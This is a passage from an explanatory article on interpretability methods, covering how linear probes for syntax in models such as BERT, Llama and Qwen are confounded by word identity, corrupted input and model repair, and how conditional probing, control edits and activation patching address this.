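The ease of memorising words varies by layer in newer models too. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They also gave each word form a random label and calculated selectivity. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes for English at five depths, with the control accuracy calculated from the selectivity.

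| Model | Predicted property | Layer 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Dictionary form | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Dictionary form | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Dictionary form | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| BERT-base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT-base | Random labels | 58.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
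| Llama-3-8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Random labels | 87.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 46.5 |

In BERT, a word's dictionary form becomes steadily harder to predict in later layers, while its inflection stays easy to predict. Accuracy on inflection falls by two points between the layer a quarter of the way through the model and the last layer, but selectivity rises by 12 points because the probe gets worse at memorising. Li and Subramani caution that dictionary forms are harder to predict than inflections anyway, because there are far more of them.

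At layer 0 of Llama, the probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones. Llama's vectors have over five times as many dimensions as BERT-base's, which gives a linear probe more parameters with which to memorise. A large model's layer 0 score may therefore partly reflect the size of its vectors, and a probe isn't necessarily weak just because it is linear.

A June 2026 study, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested word identity more strictly by checking whether probes could recover the exact token. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear map from the representations back to the model's input vectors, then scored every token in the vocabulary by how similar its input vector was to the map's output. They used up to about 3,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each and models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

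The mid-network dip in accuracy mentioned earlier occurred about 40% to 60% of the way through the layers. Gemma-2-2B shows a similar dip in the table above, but BERT declines throughout and Llama-3-8B stays almost flat through the middle. The two studies used different models and prediction tasks, so they don't show how general the dip is.

Syntactic probes often do best in the middle layers, as they did in the experiments of Arps and colleagues. In models where the word is harder to recover from those layers, easier access to the word is unlikely to explain the peak. But even halfway up, a linear probe recovers the dictionary form of at least two thirds of the words in each of the three models in the table. Experimenters who compare corruption effects across layers should therefore also report the control score at each layer.

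### What a representation adds to the word

Subtracting the layer 0 score from a later layer's score can hide contextual information. In a made-up example, 90 of 100 words have their usual part of speech, and a layer 0 probe gets only those 90 right. A probe on a later layer gets just 20 of the 90 right, but it also gets all 10 exceptions right, for a total of 30. Subtraction gives −60, even though the later layer contains the information that the word alone does not provide.

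Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both vectors. If E is the word's embedding-layer vector and H its representation at a later layer, they calculate

score([E; H]) − score([E; 0])

The brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros in place of H. In the example, a probe that could combine the two sources would get all 100 words right, and the difference would be +10. The difference measures only what H adds to E, so it does not fall when H lacks information that E already provides.

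Hewitt and colleagues measured the score in bits, as the average uncertainty about a word's label that the probe removes. In ELMo, the two methods gave these results:

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
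| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Layer 1 still does better, but its lead halves for coarse part of speech. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that much of the difference between the layers came from word identity.

Conditional probing shows that in RoBERTa's later layers, only the part-of-speech information already available at layer 0 fades, while the part that depends on context remains readable much deeper into the network. With subtraction, part-of-speech information as a whole seems to fade in the later layers. For dependency labels, conditioning on the word made the layers more alike.

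A corruption experiment can run the same calculation on both the original and the nonce sentences, taking E from the substitute word in the nonce version. If the conditional score barely changes, context adds about as much when the words make no sense together as when they do. The probe with H has more useful numbers to fit than the probe with zeros, so replacing the zeros with the representation from a model with random layers would make the comparison fairer.

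Shen and colleagues predicted BERT's representations from features of the words. At every layer, dropping the word vectors from these features hurt the prediction more than dropping the syntactic features did. The researchers advise caution about such rankings because the feature sets differ in size and detail. Still, the signal that a syntactic probe has to detect is probably fairly small compared with the lexical signal.

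### Reading the controls and the corruption together

The invented figures below show why the corruption and the controls are both needed. They give a dependency-label probe's accuracy under four explanations of its score. In each case, a layer 0 probe scores 69% on original sentences and 67% on nonce sentences.

| Invented case: what the score depends on | Original | Nonce | Random layers, original | Random layers, nonce |
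|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's usual role | 70% | 68% | 69% | 67% |
| Familiar word combinations | 88% | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| Mixing that needs no training | 88% | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Context that the trained layers use | 88% | 85% | 69% | 67% |

Corrupting the sentences lowers the score by only two or three points in three of the four cases, so this test alone can't show whether the probe needed context at all. Running the controls only on ordinary text gives the same 19-point lead over both baselines for familiar combinations and for trained use of context. Scoring the baselines on nonce sentences separates these two cases, because the lead shrinks to 3 points for familiar combinations but stays at 18 for trained use of context. The control with random layers then shows in which case any mixing would have worked.

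The real English results for mBERT resemble the last row. On nonce sentences, its label accuracy was 21.0 points above layer 0 and 20.1 points above the model with random layers, and these gaps were almost the same on the original sentences. The trained layers therefore supply contextual information that doesn't depend on the words making sense together. That information could still be fairly local, such as the fact that a noun follows "the", and a model could use it without representing the whole tree. Comparing scores for links between distant words with the same baselines would better test whether mBERT represents the whole tree.

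## When the experiment misleads

Good controls do not rule out every wrong conclusion. A probe's score can fall because the corrupted text is unfamiliar, or stay stable because the model has recovered the lost information. Even a correctly interpreted score does not show whether the model uses the structure the probe finds.

### A fall caused by unfamiliar text

A classifier can show whether the vectors of corrupted text differ from those the probe was trained on. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained classifiers to tell clean prompts from corrupted ones using only the vector for the last token. The token itself was the same in both prompts. For science questions, in all five language models they tested, the classifiers gave a corrupted prompt a higher score than a clean one at least 95% of the time at the first layer, and about 98% or more at later layers.

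They used crude corruptions, such as deleted or misspelled words, so same-class substitutes may be harder to detect. An experimenter can run the same check on any set of sentences by testing whether a classifier can separate the clean vectors from the corrupted ones. If it can't, unfamiliar vectors probably didn't cause the drop in probe accuracy.

Testing several corruption rates can also help show whether missing words explain a probe's drop in UUAS. With 5% of the words replaced, the made-up probe that needed both words of each link lost 3.3 points, and one that needed four nearby words would lose about 6. If a real probe lost 15 points at that rate, missing words could hardly explain the drop.

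But the share of corrupted tokens alone doesn't measure how unfamiliar the text has become. Chan and colleagues compared several ways of corrupting GPT-2's input, including random tokens and synonyms. They measured the average negative log-likelihood per token (NLL) and, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, how much GPT-2's continuation of the text changed.

| Damage | NLL at 5% | NLL at 30% | NLL at 50% | Change in continuation at 30% |
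|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 0.39 |
| Random words | 4.7 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 0.57 |
| Random tokens | 4.8 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 0.58 |
| Random characters | 6.1 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.88 |

At 30% corruption, random tokens raised NLL the most, but random characters changed the continuation the most. With random characters, NLL fell as corruption rose from 30% to 50%, probably because the text broke into short tokens that are easier to predict. Two types of corruption may therefore disturb the model by different amounts even when they corrupt the same share of the input or produce the same NLL.

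A control edit gives a better comparison. Chan and colleagues used one to study an attack that picks the most damaging token for each position, putting a random token at every position the attack had changed. At 30%, NLL was 11.0 with the attack and 8.5 with the random tokens, and the attack did more damage in all six models. Both versions changed the same positions, so the difference must come from the choice of tokens.

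A syntax experiment needs control edits that should do no harm. Suppose the link of interest is the one between "chef" and "sings".

| Edit | Sentence | What a fall on this link suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible words at the link | The waiter hums and the guests applaud loudly | The probe is sensitive to almost any change |
| Nonsense elsewhere | The chef sings and the carpets pray loudly | Unfamiliar text lowers the score in general |
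| Nonsense at the link | The spoon prays and the guests applaud loudly | Either of these, or the probe relied on words that make sense together |

The last drop is evidence about the words in the link only to the extent that it exceeds both control drops. With GPT-2, the control nonsense has to come before the link. La Malfa and colleagues used synonyms as this kind of control in their experiments and found signs of a problem with the procedure.

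Retraining the probe on corrupted text tests how much of the drop in performance is due to the probe, but the retrained probe may rely on different cues. The same problem limits the 2022 results of Arps and colleagues. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives an example of a probe's reliance on particular cues, using a robot-control model that receives camera images and a written instruction. A probe predicted the robot's progress on its task very well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Its output barely changed when "pear" was replaced with "apple" in the instruction and the images stayed the same, so it probably relied only on the images.

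A probe trained on altered instructions did respond to such changes, but its R² was only 0.33. Noisier training labels and a different layer explain part of that drop. The original and retrained probes seem to have used different information, so a study of syntax should report results from both on the same corrupted sentences.

Retraining the probe doesn't help if the language model itself processes unfamiliar text poorly. Garg and Beck tested this with a small model trained to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Its accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After further training on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, its accuracy didn't fall to 50% until 90% were corrupted, and it still got 99.7% of the clean sequences right. The corrupted sequences therefore contained information that the original model hadn't learned to use. But further training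 changes the model's vectors, so it can't show what the original model represents.

### A stable score caused by repair

The opposite mistake is to treat a stable score as proof that the probe did not need the information carried by the replaced words. The model may have inferred that information from the rest of the sentence. BERT was trained to predict words that had been replaced by mask symbols or, less often, by random words, so its later layers may restore much of what a missing noun would have supplied.

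Garg and Beck studied this kind of repair in five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions about science, common sense and short passages. Garg and Beck corrupted 10% to 100% of the question, or of the passage and question together, by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or by inserting irrelevant sentences. They left the answer choices intact. At 50% corruption, for example, "George wants to warm his hands quickly" became "an wants to warm or a the".

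Accuracy fell steadily as the corruption rate rose, so any repair was incomplete. A correct answer is also weak evidence that the model restored the sentence. For example, the correct answer to the question about George is "dry palms", which a model might choose using only "warm", "rubbing" and the list of options.

Garg and Beck used activation patching to see where the damage mattered. This method runs a model on one input and overwrites some of its internal vectors with those saved from a run on another input. If the result changes, the information in those vectors affects it.

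They ran the models on the corrupted input and restored the clean vectors, first at the corrupted positions and then at the intact ones. In the small number-sequence model, restoring a corrupted position in the first layer had about 20 times as much effect on the answer as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions had more effect. In the last layers, almost all the effect came from the final position, where the model predicts the next number. The five large models showed a similar shift from corrupted to intact positions, at a depth that varied by task.

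The shift alone doesn't prove the model repaired anything. Attention passes information to later positions in any sentence, so damage would spread from corrupted to intact positions even if the model never fixed it. The vectors at the final position are better evidence. When the small model gave the right answer, the vectors from the corrupted and clean runs stayed close, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When it failed, the similarity dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer. The difference was less clear in the large models, especially on multiple-choice questions.

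Garg and Beck show that the effects of corruption depend on depth, but we can't tell from their results at which layer a syntax tree becomes readable again. They did not test syntax, and they tested arithmetic only in small models built for the purpose. They also read most of their vectors at the final position, whereas a syntactic probe reads each word at its own position.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) found a similar dependence after slightly changing the vector of a single token. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers, which the paper attributes to the model converging on its next-word prediction. A probe on the last layers may therefore give almost normal results for a corrupted sentence, even if the model never recovered the sentence's structure.

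The invented UUAS scores below show what a probe on one layer can miss.

| Layer | Clean text | Corrupted: words never needed | Corrupted: damage repaired | Corrupted: damage remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65 | 64 | 54 | 54 |
| 6 | 79 | 78 | 70 | 67 |
| 9 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 68 |

A probe on layer 9 can't distinguish a sentence that the model repaired from one in which the replaced words never mattered, but a probe on layer 3 can. Many studies, including Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's, probe only the layer that does best on clean text, and the repair may already be complete at that layer.

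The late recovery in the table may also occur because the model needs more layers to build a tree from odd words. To distinguish between the two explanations, an experimenter can train a classifier on clean text to identify words from their vectors, then apply it at the corrupted positions. If "flight" becomes easier to recover in later layers from the position where "spoon" replaced it, the model is restoring the original word. If only the tree recovers, the model is probably parsing the sentence with "spoon" in it.

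The model is also less likely to repair the input when the remaining words give few clues to the missing ones. Testing several corruption shares helps here too, because a model that fills gaps from context should do so less well as the context disappears. If repair keeps the probe's score stable, that is still evidence of contextual information, because the model can restore a word only from the others. But it doesn't show that the probe can do without that word's contribution.

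### Structure that the model may not use

A probe may find structure in a model's vectors that the model doesn't use. Agarwal and colleagues tested the connection between such structure and its use in the 32-model study mentioned at the start. For grammar, they used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" is correct and the version ending in "donates" is not.

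The researchers tested masked and autoregressive models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntactic probes: the structural probe, a variant with a more restricted map, and a probe that predicts each word's head. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's layer 0 vector from its representation.

They also trained a control probe on a task unrelated to syntax, predicting the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. Because GloVe ignores context, the control score reflects the general quality of a model's representations. If that score predicted grammatical accuracy as well as a syntactic probe's score did, the syntactic probe's success would be weak evidence about syntax.

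None of the three syntactic probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. For the structural probe, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy is 1.3 points higher for every ten-point increase in UUAS, and that differences in UUAS explain only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models. Probe scores were significantly related to accuracy on only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena, anaphor agreement, which is the matching of words like "himself" to their antecedents. That result could be spurious, since the control probe unexpectedly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms.

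The researchers also checked, for individual sentences from four difficult sets, whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. On three of the sets, the two outcomes agreed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Unrelated outcomes would agree about 50% of the time if the probe and the model were each right about half the time.

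These results are good evidence against using a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability, but weaker evidence that models ignore the structure that probes find. With 32 models, the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to +3.0 points of accuracy for every additional ten points of UUAS, so a modest relationship remains possible. Comparing models also can't show what happens inside any one of them, and Agarwal and colleagues did not change any representations to see whether the predictions changed.

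#### Changing a vector and watching the effect

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* tested such changes on 13 models, using questions like "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?". The embedded subject and verb ("he ate", "him to eat") are one link apart in both trees. But at most layers of all 13 models, structural probes placed the two words closer together after "think", and farther apart after "expect", than in "What did she see him eat?".

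The researchers then patched the main verb by running an "expect" question and overwriting the vector for "expect" with the vector for a verb like "think" from a matching question. The linguistic theory they were testing predicts that this patch moves "what" and "him" apart and "him" and "eat" closer together, and that the reverse patch does the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. In 11 of the 13, both word pairs moved as predicted for at least one of the two patches. Patching in a verb of the same kind had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

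If the signs were random and independent, only about one model in 13 would satisfy all four predictions. The result is therefore good evidence that the verb's vector influences the structure the probe finds at later layers. Patching also leaves the text unchanged, so unfamiliar words and extra tokens can't explain the effect. But the study measured only changes in other representations, so it leaves open whether the model's answers depend on them.

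#### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared probe results with the models' answers on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Always choosing the nearest noun therefore gives the right answer only for "told". The test has 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each kind, and the table shows results for the 24 of the "promised" kind.

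| Model | Task | Model's answers correct | Best probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | Answer a question | 25.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | Choose a paraphrase | 50.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | Answer a question | 79.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | Choose a paraphrase | 58.3% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who leaves but often fail to use this information. Two of their own checks weaken this conclusion. The first averaged results over both orders of the two answer options, and the 14-billion-parameter model was then right on 94% of these sentences. Much of its 42-point gap on paraphrases may therefore come from the question format. The smaller model was right on only 50% to 65% in such versions, so its gap remains.

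The second check tests whether a probe relies on particular verbs. It might recognise "promised" and always choose the first person named. When the researchers tested probes on verbs missing from the training data, accuracy hardly changed for the 14-billion-parameter model with their standard inputs (95.8% and 94.4%), but fell sharply for the six smaller models. The smallest model's 90.3% may therefore partly reflect verb recognition, so the largest gap in the study is poor evidence that a model represents syntax it doesn't use.

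They also tried to change the models' answers. Adding the direction found by the probe to the vectors of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct corrected none of its 18 wrong answers to the "promised" questions, at any strength. Patching in vectors from other sentences did change answers. In the version of this model without instruction tuning, patching helped most at layers 18 to 20, and the probe did best at layer 18. In the tuned version, patching helped most at layer 26, while the probe did best at layer 16 overall and at layer 19 on the "promised" sentences alone. A larger tuned model also showed a ten-layer gap. Two tuned models and 48 sentences are too few to establish the exact size of the gap, but the best layer for a probe is clearly not always the best layer for changing an answer.

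A model may use a piece of information even when editing it has no effect. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found that BERT stores syntactic information redundantly. They estimated how much information each half of a word's vector contains about the word's depth in the syntax tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information) and the second 2.6, but the whole vector contained only 2.7, so most of the information was available in both halves. If a probe reads one copy while the model uses the other, editing the probe's copy has no effect.

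To solve this, they hid random parts of the vector while training the probe, so that it had to learn to use every copy. They then edited the vectors for sentences like "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where either "was" or "were" can fit, depending on how the sentence is parsed. Edits based on the new probes generally changed BERT's choice more than edits based on ordinary ones. The new probes' edits also changed the output of a version of BERT trained to answer questions, for which an earlier method had found no effect. The failed edits in the "promised" experiment could have a similar cause, since they followed a single direction found by an ordinary probe.

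With little extra work, a corruption experiment can also test whether the model uses the structure that the probe finds. In the nonsense sentence "The spoon near the windows prays", the probe should link "spoon" to "prays", and the model should give "prays" a higher probability than "pray". If the probe still finds the link after corruption but the model no longer prefers "prays", the structure can be read from the representations but isn't enough for the model to choose the right form. To test whether the subject's vector affects that choice, the experimenter can then patch in the vector for "spoons" and see whether the model switches to "pray".

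### A checklist for published results

- Which words did the researchers replace? Look for the share in each word class, and for whether the probed words themselves changed.
- Are the corrupted sentences grammatical, and does the original tree still fit them?
- Did the baselines, such as a layer 0 probe and a model with random layers, face the same corrupted text?
- Did the probe learn from clean text, corrupted text or both? Scores from both kinds of training help separate a probe's unfamiliarity with the text from missing information.
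- Is there a control edit? A sensible replacement at the same positions, or nonsense elsewhere in the sentence, should lower the score much less than the edit being tested.
- Does the study test several corruption shares, and does it average over repeated random draws instead of keeping the worst result for each sentence?
- Does it show clean and corrupted scores for every layer? A stable score at one late layer may be due to repair.
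- Does the conclusion say that the model uses the structure? That requires a test of the model's predictions or an intervention on its vectors, preferably on the same sentences.
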